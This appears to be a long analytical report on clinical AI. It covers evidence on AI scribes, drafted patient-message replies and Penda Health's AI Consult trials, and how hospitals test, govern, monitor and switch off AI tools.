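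An observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres found a similar figure. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, the 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than colleagues who did not. Clinicians who choose a scribe may differ from those who don't, but the agreement with the Wisconsin result makes a saving of 15 to 20 minutes a day plausible for regular users. That saving is less plausible for a hospital that gives everyone a licence and sees use as low as UCLA's.

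Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor could update the scribe without notice, so the Wisconsin result describes a service over 24 weeks rather than a particular model.

### Effects on burnout

Clinicians' reported well-being improved more clearly than their use of time. In Wisconsin, the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The average exhaustion score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), but this was not statistically significant because the trial had two main outcomes and required a p-value below 0.025 for each.

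At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe, even though DAX Copilot had not measurably saved time. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers on the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved is unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. Clinicians interviewed in Wisconsin described paying more attention to the patient and having less to keep in mind. People given a promising new tool may also report feeling better for a while. Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and the burnout results came from their own survey answers.

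*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the scribe may not have caused the whole drop. In a UCLA study, for example, even the control group got faster at writing notes.

The financial case for an AI scribe may depend on replacing human scribes rather than on saving clinicians time. UW Health had been paying for remote human scribes for 250 clinicians. After expanding the AI scribe to 556 users, it needed human scribes for only 35 and cut the cost by $4.4 million. This also makes rollback harder, because a hospital that switches off the AI scribe may no longer have human scribes to fall back on.

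### Errors in drafted notes

The trials provide much less evidence about errors than about time. UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. There was one mild safety event. Physicians could only report the errors they noticed, so the ratings probably understate how often omissions occurred.

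In an audit of 7,966 notes in Wisconsin, the average scores were 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The team's toolkit used a language model for this kind of grading. These averages suggest that the typical note was good, but they don't show how many notes had dangerous omissions.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a more direct way to find errors in AI-drafted notes. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for wrongly included information, omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias. They also rated the harm each error could cause if left uncorrected. Physicians who were present at the visit are well placed to notice what a draft has left out, provided they check it before their memory fades.

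Omissions seem to be common across products. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six scribes for primary care, found that every scribe made at least one omission.

In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe trying Epic's own scribe. It turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error that is easy to catch. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had talked about their cancer. A tired reader could easily miss that line because it is grammatical, medically sensible and about the right patient.

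The sharpest drop in documentation quality in these studies came from a change to the hospital's own template. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot that preceded the Wisconsin trial, which involved 20 clinicians between June and October 2024. The old template automatically listed every diagnosis entered during the visit, which reminded clinicians to document each one. Staff left this list out of the new template to simplify it, expecting to rely on the AI-drafted text. Coding accuracy (how well the recorded diagnoses matched the note) fell from 79% to 35%.

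Staff found the fault by reading the notes from 797 visits. They restored the list and retrained clinicians, and accuracy returned to 80%. Automated monitoring tracked scribe use, time in notes and after-hours work. All three got worse while the fault was present, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that watched only those measures could have missed a fault that affected most notes.

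Reading notes by hand took professional coders almost 600 hours, so the team built a checker with GPT-4o. Its overall scores tracked the coders' closely, but it missed about a third of the diagnoses it should have found. The hospital could use the checker to see whether documentation was getting worse, but it was not reliable enough to correct individual charts.

### Drafted replies to patients' messages

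Patients in most American health systems can message their doctors through a portal. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* cites a 157% increase in messages during the pandemic, and the volume has stayed high. Vendors responded with tools that place a draft reply beneath each message for the clinician to edit, send or ignore.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of language-model drafts of replies to patients. Most used simulated or anonymised messages, and in these studies raters often judged GPT-4's drafts as good as doctors' replies or better, and sometimes more empathetic. In the live pilots, mainly in Epic's inbox and often with GPT-4, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time.

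Checking a drafted reply can take as long as writing a short one, and two 2024 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages found no saving in reply time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al.) reports on a five-week pilot at Stanford in which clinicians used about 20% of drafts. Time spent on replies did not change, though clinicians reported a lighter workload. At the University of California, San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and sent replies that were about 18% longer, with no reduction in reply time.

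Limited access to the chart is one reason the drafts need so much editing. In the primary care setting described in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the model had access to a patient's medications but not the clinic notes. Reviewers found that 40.3% of the general draft replies and 53.2% of the clerical ones had shortcomings in how they conveyed information. A draft written without the notes can contradict what the doctor told the patient last week, and a reader can't tell this from the draft alone.

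Doctors may miss errors in AI drafts even if they edit heavily, as they did in the pilots. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer messages in a simulated record and planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors failed to correct the errors about two-thirds of the time, and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The sample was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients, but these doctors knew that researchers were studying their replies, which would normally encourage care.

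### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' work during the visit. Penda carried out the study with OpenAI, which paid for it and took part in the analysis.

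Penda had first tried rule-based decision support, building decision trees for some common conditions into its record in 2019 and 2020. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the same time. But the rules covered only a small part of what clinical officers see.

The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's reviewers found no harmful advice in a sample of 100 cases, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The larger problem was that clinicians consulted the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

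For the second version, in January 2025, Penda removed the button. GPT-4o now reviewed the chart automatically whenever a clinician finished an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication list. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant there was advice the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert opened a box that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but they could still reject the advice.

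Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Some red alerts called for a fuller patient history than a busy clinic could take, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of the next, half-written section, which produced another red alert.

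The tool became slow only in live use, when many people were using it at once. Penda's staff discovered this when they sat with clinicians at every clinic and saw advice arriving after the clinicians had made their decisions. Engineers reworked the software until the average response took less than three seconds. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, since a more capable model that answered too late would have been less useful.

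### How coaching changed the response to alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. Their main measure of use was the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert.

At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged most of them sound, and in March began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits. Clinicians also saw their own unresolved rates and how they ranked against their peers, and many were surprised by where they stood. By the end, the share had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool but was still about 40% among those without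 it.

The tool's effect on errors also changed. Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians to grade the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the reduction in errors relative to clinicians without the tool.

| Type of error | First month, training only | March and April, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
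| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Coaching is a likely reason for the improvement, but the faster software came into use around the same time, and the study cannot separate their effects. The estimates are also imprecise enough that their ranges overlap.

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. That would be a large benefit across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, if the notes reflect the care. But the graders could see only the notes, so a clinician who began writing down questions they had always asked would seem to have improved. Notes in the tool group were longer, at about 600 characters by the end compared with 490. The graders also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

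Clinicians with the tool began to make fewer mistakes before it intervened in a visit. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. They may have learned better medicine, or which details the software checked for in the note. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

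Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain that gap, and only about 40% of patients answered.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, two of them about patients who died. One patient was an infant with low oxygen levels. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. The other was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool, so the red alerts about the heart and lungs were hidden. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

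The second death raises a difficulty for silent trials, because a hospital that hides a tool's output can't act on it, even when the output is right. The hospital could have a clinician outside the trial review hidden warnings about immediate danger during the day and telephone the ward when one looks urgent.

### The randomised trial that followed

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool still ran on GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical help to Penda but had no role in the study.

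Treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment probably reversed the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the control group. The confidence interval for the adjusted result runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

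The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that comments on every kind of visit. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Confirming an effect of that size would take about 32,000 patients, based on the sample-size formula used earlier and the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician.

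Other results were more favourable. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes better in the tool group. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost four cents, excluding engineering and support. When the results came out in June 2026, the NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) put the better decisions in its headline. As in the earlier study, the evidence for better decisions comes from what clinicians wrote down.

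The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice in full in 195 cases, in part in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 284 cases.

Those figures suggest that the next improvement would have to come from clinicians using more of the good advice, most of which they left at least partly unused. GPT-4o was an old model by the time the results appeared, and a newer one would probably give fewer than 42 bad alerts in 1,000, but clinicians would not use more of its good advice unless they also trusted it more. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier rollout had come with coaching and rankings.

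### Does a human reviewer make a tool safe?

Vendors and hospitals often answer concerns about errors by pointing out that a clinician reviews everything. Review is an effective safeguard only if clinicians recognise and reject bad output and accept good output. Penda's clinicians often failed to accept good output, and experiments with planted errors test whether reviewers catch bad output.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from GPT-4o available. Half the doctors received the model's advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole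 adjusted gap came from the three faulty cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those.

Automation bias may explain only part of the gap between the two groups. The comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap is help that the other doctors did not get. A third group working without AI would have shown how many mistakes the bad advice caused. Even so, the doctors still missed many of the planted errors, although they had been taught that models make mistakes and were free to consult other sources.

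Suppose 3% of a tool's drafts in routine use contain a dangerous error, and doctors miss two-thirds of these, as in Biro and colleagues' message simulation. Of every 1,000 drafts, 30 would be dangerous, and doctors would catch 10 and send the other 20. Review is worth having, but a hospital would be badly wrong to count on it to catch all 30.

Better models should help even if they make reviewers less careful. If the error rate fell to 0.5% and doctors began to miss 90% of the errors because they saw so few, between four and five dangerous drafts per 1,000 would get through instead of 20. Whether patients are better off depends on how many errors doctors make when they write replies themselves, which most pilots of message drafts have not measured.

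Whether the clinician or the tool goes first may also matter. AI Consult comments after the clinician has entered a diagnosis or a prescription, by which time they have already formed a view. When the tool drafts a reply or note first, the clinician has to find its faults without having written anything to compare it with. This may be one reason Penda's clinicians tended to underuse advice while the doctors in the message simulation accepted too much. The two groups also differed in training, setting and task, and no trial has compared the two orders directly.

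### How these failures differ from those of older alerts

When the Brigham's reminder system recommended mammograms for a baby boy, users complained at once. A language model's mistake is more likely to be a plausible sentence in an otherwise reasonable note, so users are less likely to notice it. The mistake creates no override to log, and a hospital can't use a control chart to track how many sentences the model left out.

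Rules can fail silently too, as the Brigham's lead-test alert did, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a broken rule fails the same way each time it runs on the same data, whereas a scribe may record a penicillin allergy at one visit and omit it at the next because the patient mentioned it while the doctor was talking. Finding such errors requires comparing many drafts with what people said.

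AI Consult can also give false reassurance, because it shows a green tick where an older drug-interaction alert would have stayed silent. Korom and colleagues' graders found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final treatment rating was green. The colours were still informative, since the rate was 68.1% where a red alert remained. In three of the safety reports, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a clinician prescribed a drug unsuitable for early pregnancy.

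In other respects the comparison favours language models. Some rule-based alerts confused eye drops with tablets, or made similar mistakes, because a rule could not use the context in the chart. A language model can use that context, and it can also comment on problems for which nobody has written a rule. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. This is one clinician's account, but Penda's decision trees were written for a short list of common conditions and probably would not have helped.

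A model may not use the context it has. A clinician at Penda complained that AI Consult kept issuing red alerts about injected drugs, even after the clinician had written in the note that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

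## How hospitals decide what to switch on and off

A hospital that uses a large vendor's electronic health record system may have dozens of AI features available to configure. Someone has to decide which ones to turn on, test them, and later decide whether to keep them. National surveys show how many hospitals use such tools and how many say they test them. There is less evidence on switching tools off, and it comes mostly from single hospitals.

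### What hospitals say they test

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 answers to the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital information technology. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as sepsis scores. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% tested for bias, that is, whether the models worked less well for some groups of patients. Nearly four in five used models from the vendor of their electronic health record.

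These testing figures are easy to misread. The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) separated hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only a few.

| Hospitals using predictive models that reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at least some for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
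| Testing all or most for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Testing at least some for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Testing all or most for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring at least some after launch | not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring all or most after launch | not asked | 58% |

Nong and colleagues' figures of 61% and 44% are close to the "all or most" figures for 2023, so they probably include only the more thorough hospitals. Many of the other hospitals did some testing.

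Many hospitals still do not test their predictive models thoroughly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check on most or all of them in 2024. At another 33%, none of the three checks covered most models. In Chang and colleagues' brief, respondents at 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

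A "yes" in these surveys can also cover very different amounts of testing. Epic (2025) provides tools that let health systems measure a model's performance on their own data. A hospital could truthfully report a local test of accuracy whether it ran such a tool once on old records or ran a silent trial for a year and removed the effect of doctors' own suspicions from the scores. Only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and those with little to report may have been less likely to reply, though the researchers weighted the answers to allow for differences in size, ownership and location.

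Hospitals were also more likely to test models of inpatient risk than models for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong and colleagues suspected that hospitals wrongly assume administrative tools are safe. A scheduling model, for instance, might predict that patients without a car will miss appointments. If the clinic then double-books their slots, those patients will wait longer when they turn up.

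### Generative AI arrived faster than the checks

The 2024 questions about testing covered only predictive models, but hospitals have since adopted language models very quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 69% that used predictive models. The 2024 figure for generative AI counted only tools connected to the record. By that measure, use almost doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

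AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. Hospitals that used any AI reported an average of nine of the 16 uses on the survey's list. Among hospitals with generative tools, 85% had tools from outside companies and 61% had tools from their electronic health record vendor. The vendor's share was much larger for some tasks. For example, 77% of the hospitals that used AI to write portal messages relied entirely on that vendor.

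Even hospitals with their own data scientists rely on vendors for predictive models. *A survey of extant organizational and computational setups for deploying predictive models* describes interviews with 20 academic health systems between February and May 2020. Fourteen had a predictive model in live use. Twelve of these ran vendor-supplied models through the vendor's setup, usually without retraining them on local patient data. Ten ran models they had built themselves, and eight did both.

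The interviewers also asked who managed the models:

- In ten systems, separate research groups built models and asked the technology department to install them. This produced many new ideas, but a model could be abandoned if nobody arranged its upkeep.
- In two, the technology department bought models from outside and ran them with the help of committees. These models were likely to last longer, but the systems built little of their own.
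- Eight had, or were setting up, a dedicated AI team of engineers, clinicians and managers.

Hospitals trained most home-built models on a database refreshed overnight, then ran some of them on live data, where values can arrive late or in a different format. Good results on the overnight copy may not carry over, so a hospital needs to test each model on the feed the live tool will use.

### Why small hospitals can't simply copy large ones

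Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 96% of hospitals with more than 400 beds used predictive models in their electronic health records, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100. The gap was wider between hospitals in multi-hospital systems (86%) and independent ones (37%). Use also varied by vendor, with 90% of hospitals on the market leader's record system using such models, compared with 50% of the rest.

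Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger systems and those that built their own models were more likely to check accuracy and bias locally.

Low patient numbers make it hard for rural hospitals to test a model themselves, as do the more commonly cited shortages of money and staff. A silent trial of a sepsis score can require about 12,300 encounters. A rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need more than 12 years to collect that many, and the vendor would have replaced the model several times by then.

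Small hospitals therefore need to pool their results with hospitals that have similar patients, through a regional network or the vendor. They can still check locally whether the tool works at all, for example whether it reads the right laboratory field and whether the alert reaches someone on duty at night. Such checks need a few dozen test cases rather than thousands of patients. Vendor help matters most to these hospitals. Epic said in October 2026 that it would keep supplying documentation and evaluation tools after a federal rule dropped some disclosure requirements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends*.

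Generative tools may be reaching small hospitals before that help does. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. An AI scribe is easier to install than a risk score because it needs much less of the record's structured data.

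Among hospitals that had generative AI in their electronic health records in 2024 or planned to within a year, Everson and colleagues found that those that tested their predictive models more thoroughly were less likely to have it already. Half of the hospitals that did all three checks on most of their models already had it, compared with 78% of those that did only one. Careful testing may have slowed some hospitals down, but large chains that adopt tools everywhere at once could produce the same pattern.

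### Holding back, launching everything, and piloting

Diaz reported in September 2026 that Memorial Health in Savannah was holding off on 50 Epic AI features and would introduce them gradually, under clinical oversight. Inspira Health in New Jersey, by contrast, went live on Epic with 50 AI tools, according to *Inspira launches Epic EHR with 50 AI suite tools* in Becker's Hospital Review. Penn State Health signed up for Epic's whole AI suite but was deciding which tools to launch on the first day and which to leave until staff had settled in, according to *Health systems begin activating Epic’s new features*, also in Becker's.

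No published results show which of these hospitals chose best. Pittsburgh's experience with order entry is a reason to favour Penn State's approach, because staff who are still learning a new record system will find it harder to notice when a summary leaves something out. If Inspira's error rates rise, it will also be hard to tell whether the cause is the record system, one of the 50 tools or staff inexperience.

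Other hospitals start with a handful of users. Northeast Georgia Health System's *NGHS one of five early adopters of new AI tool* (2026) describes a pilot of Epic's charting tool with 15 nurses and two patient care technicians. A pilot this small can reveal awkward screens and common errors, but its users would probably not encounter an error that occurs once in several thousand notes. Nurses who volunteer for a pilot may also check drafts more carefully than colleagues who get the tool later.

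Some uses of AI never reach a pilot. Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, reports that technology leaders at organizations including Mass General Brigham and Reid Health still rule some out.

### What formal reviews require

Duke University Health System has one of the best-documented review processes, which Bedoya and colleagues described in 2022 in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. Teams register each algorithm with an oversight committee. The algorithm then goes through development, a silent evaluation, a limited live evaluation and general use, and the committee must approve each move to the next stage. Duke was managing 52 models this way at the time.

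Stanford Health Care puts more weight on whether a tool is worth having. Its reviewers simulate how many patients would benefit given the staff available to respond, project the costs and look for ethical conflicts. In 2024, Callahan and colleagues reported in *NEJM Catalyst* that two of the first six tools reviewed had moved to planning and implementation.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance is voluntary and leaves hospitals to scale their checks to the risk.

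| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Duke | Registration, silent evaluation and a limited live evaluation, with approval at each step | Continued monitoring under the same committee |
| Stanford | Simulated benefit, costs, ethical review and technical feasibility | A monitoring and evaluation plan agreed during the review |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Written policies, a governance body, evidence from the vendor, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training | Regular quality checks and confidential reporting of safety events |

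Duke's process requires the most evidence. Its silent stage could catch a score that only repeats what doctors already suspect, and its limited live stage shows whether clinicians act on the result. It also requires staff that most hospitals don't have. More hospitals could follow the national guidance, but a hospital could satisfy much of it with a policy, a committee and a training course, without learning how well a particular tool works on its patients.

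Many hospitals save effort by sorting tools before review. One health system in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* gives applications from "known and trusted vendors" a quick review and higher-risk tools a fuller one. Trust in the vendor is a poor basis for sorting, because even a vendor hospitals know well can supply a bad tool. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan. It would be better to sort tools by the consequences of an error and how likely someone is to notice it. A tool that suggests dashboard colours could then get the quick review, while one that prepares drug orders would need the fuller one, whoever made it.

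### Retiring an alert at Rochester

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York hurriedly introduced an interruptive alert that prompted clinicians to order isolation precautions for patients with possible symptoms. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* explains that nobody had planned how to evaluate or remove it. By late 2022 it was the health system's most frequent interruptive alert, appearing about 8,200 times a week, and only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms had the right precautions ordered.

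When the informatics team proposed retiring the alert, infection prevention staff objected that fewer patients would be isolated. The two groups agreed to track both the number of alerts and the share of patients with precautions, then made three changes:

1. In October 2022 they added a button for people who were not on the patient's care team. Alerts increased, at least partly because the button closed the alert without stopping it from returning.
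2. In February 2023 they required two symptoms instead of one. Alerts fell, but so did the share of patients with precautions, to 14%.
3. In March 2023 they removed the alert from hospital wards, emergency departments and urgent care. In its place, the order for a COVID-19 test now added the precautions automatically if the doctor marked the patient as symptomatic.

After the last change, alerts fell to about 1,450 a week and the share with precautions rose to 61%. On average, doctors ordered precautions about a minute before the test instead of 20 minutes after it.

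The infection staff were right to insist on a clinical measure, because a team that counted only alerts would have judged the second step a success. The third step worked because, besides making the warning quieter, it put the correct order in front of doctors when they were already thinking about COVID-19, and they could leave it in place without any effort.

The study had no comparison group, and the pandemic was changing throughout. The new panel worked only for patients tested during that hospital visit, and the study measured success only in those patients, so people who had tested positive at home could have gone without precautions and not appeared in the figures. Rochester kept the interruptive alert in its outpatient clinics, where staff needed to move infectious patients out of the waiting room quickly.

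Retiring alerts one at a time is slow. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's Clickbusters programme, clinicians learned a ten-step method for reviewing alerts and competed to improve them. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2022 that two three-month rounds covered 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts and cut weekly alert firings by more than 70,000, or 15%. That is a useful reduction, but it doesn't show whether patients did better or worse without those alerts.

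### What a rollback needs

Removing an unpopular alert over several months is much easier than stopping a harmful tool on a Saturday night. For example, a language model that drafts discharge summaries might start omitting some patients' drug allergies after an unannounced update.

Somebody on duty has to be able to stop the tool without calling a meeting. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made several groups accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more problems, but each can assume that another will act. One named person should decide whether to stop the tool, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Frontline staff should be able to suspend it on their own ward while they wait for that decision.

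Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 after nurses complained, but summaries that omit allergies produce few complaints, so a hospital using them needs another trigger, which it can set in advance. Suppose reviewers check 50 summaries a week and normally find serious errors in 3% of them, or one or two a week. The hospital could agree to suspend the tool if they find five or more in one week. With the true error rate still at 3%, this would happen by chance in about 1.7% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true rate jumped to 10%, the rule would have a 57% chance of stopping the tool in the first week and an 81% chance within two. A single summary containing another patient's history should also be enough to stop it.

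Before launch, the hospital should find out whether it can turn off this feature alone, on selected wards, without waiting for the vendor. In Spokane, hospital staff knew about the missing orders within days, but the permanent fix to the menu had to come from Cerner and took almost 11 months. The team should practise turning the feature off in the live system, outside busy hours, and check that it disappears from every screen. If a language model runs on a supplier's server, the hospital may be able to switch the tool off but not restore an earlier version.

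A hospital that switches a system off needs a fallback that staff still know how to use. Veterans Affairs only paused new launches, but Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles suspended order entry altogether in January 2003, about three months after it began introducing it, because hundreds of doctors objected that it was slow and unsafe. They could go back to paper at once because they had been using it until the previous autumn. The *Washington Post* reported in 2005 that the system had cost $34 million and that doctors were still writing orders by hand, without the automatic checks that had sharply cut errors at the Brigham.

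Hospitals today may have less to fall back on if they switch software off. Inspira expected its move to Epic to let it turn off about 100 other applications. UW Health let most of its human scribes go once the AI scribe was established. For discharge summaries, the fallback is for doctors to write them, so the hospital has to know how many extra hours that would take each day and who would work them.

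Switching the tool off doesn't correct the summaries it has already written, so the hospital also needs to check on patients already affected. A family doctor may be prescribing from a faulty summary, and another AI tool may copy the omission into the next one. The hospital needs a list of every summary from the faulty version, which it can produce only if it stored the version with each one. Pharmacists could then compare the allergy lists in those summaries with the patients' charts, starting with patients who went home on antibiotics, and phone anyone at risk.

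### Whether people can go back to working without AI

A fallback also depends on the skill of the people who use it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested this in 2025, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, with data from four Polish colonoscopy centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but then used it for only some examinations, depending on the date.

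The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

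Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that doctors who had become used to the markers searched less carefully without them.

Loss of skill alone would not obviously explain the last row of the table, which shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. A change in the patients or in working conditions could have lowered both later figures. The doctors may have been busier, since the total number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but it was observational and could not rule out such changes.

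The comparison between the two later groups is more reliable because both come from the same months. The difference is about three points in favour of AI, which could be due to chance.

So the study gives reason to worry that AI erodes skill, but it doesn't prove it. It covers one task, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors might also recover after a few weeks without AI, but nobody measured this. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital should measure performance without the tool before launch, keep some work free of it, and measure again. If unaided performance has dropped, the plan for switching the tool off should include extra time or a second reader.

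### The cost of waiting

Every precaution delays tools that might help, and a hospital that waits a year for a perfect review goes without their benefits for that year. In the MetroHealth trial, patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when pharmacists acted on a sepsis score, even though the score was mediocre. AI scribes seem to relieve exhaustion among clinicians who use them regularly.

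Waiting also doesn't stop doctors from using AI. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI. If a hospital offers no approved tool, some of its doctors will probably paste notes into a public one, where the hospital can't log or correct the output.

A simple calculation helps to show when holding back is worthwhile. Suppose a tool has a probability p of containing a serious fault that a pilot would find. If it is sound, it prevents b injuries during the months the pilot would take. If it is faulty, it causes h injuries before someone switches it off. Keeping it off most wards during the pilot prevents more harm than it costs when:

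p × h > (1 − p) × b

With b = 3 and h = 12, the pilot is worth the delay if the chance of a fault is above 20%. If good monitoring and a tested switch would end the harm after one injury instead of 12, the chance of a fault would have to exceed 75% to justify waiting, so a hospital that can stop a feature quickly can more often justify launching it sooner.

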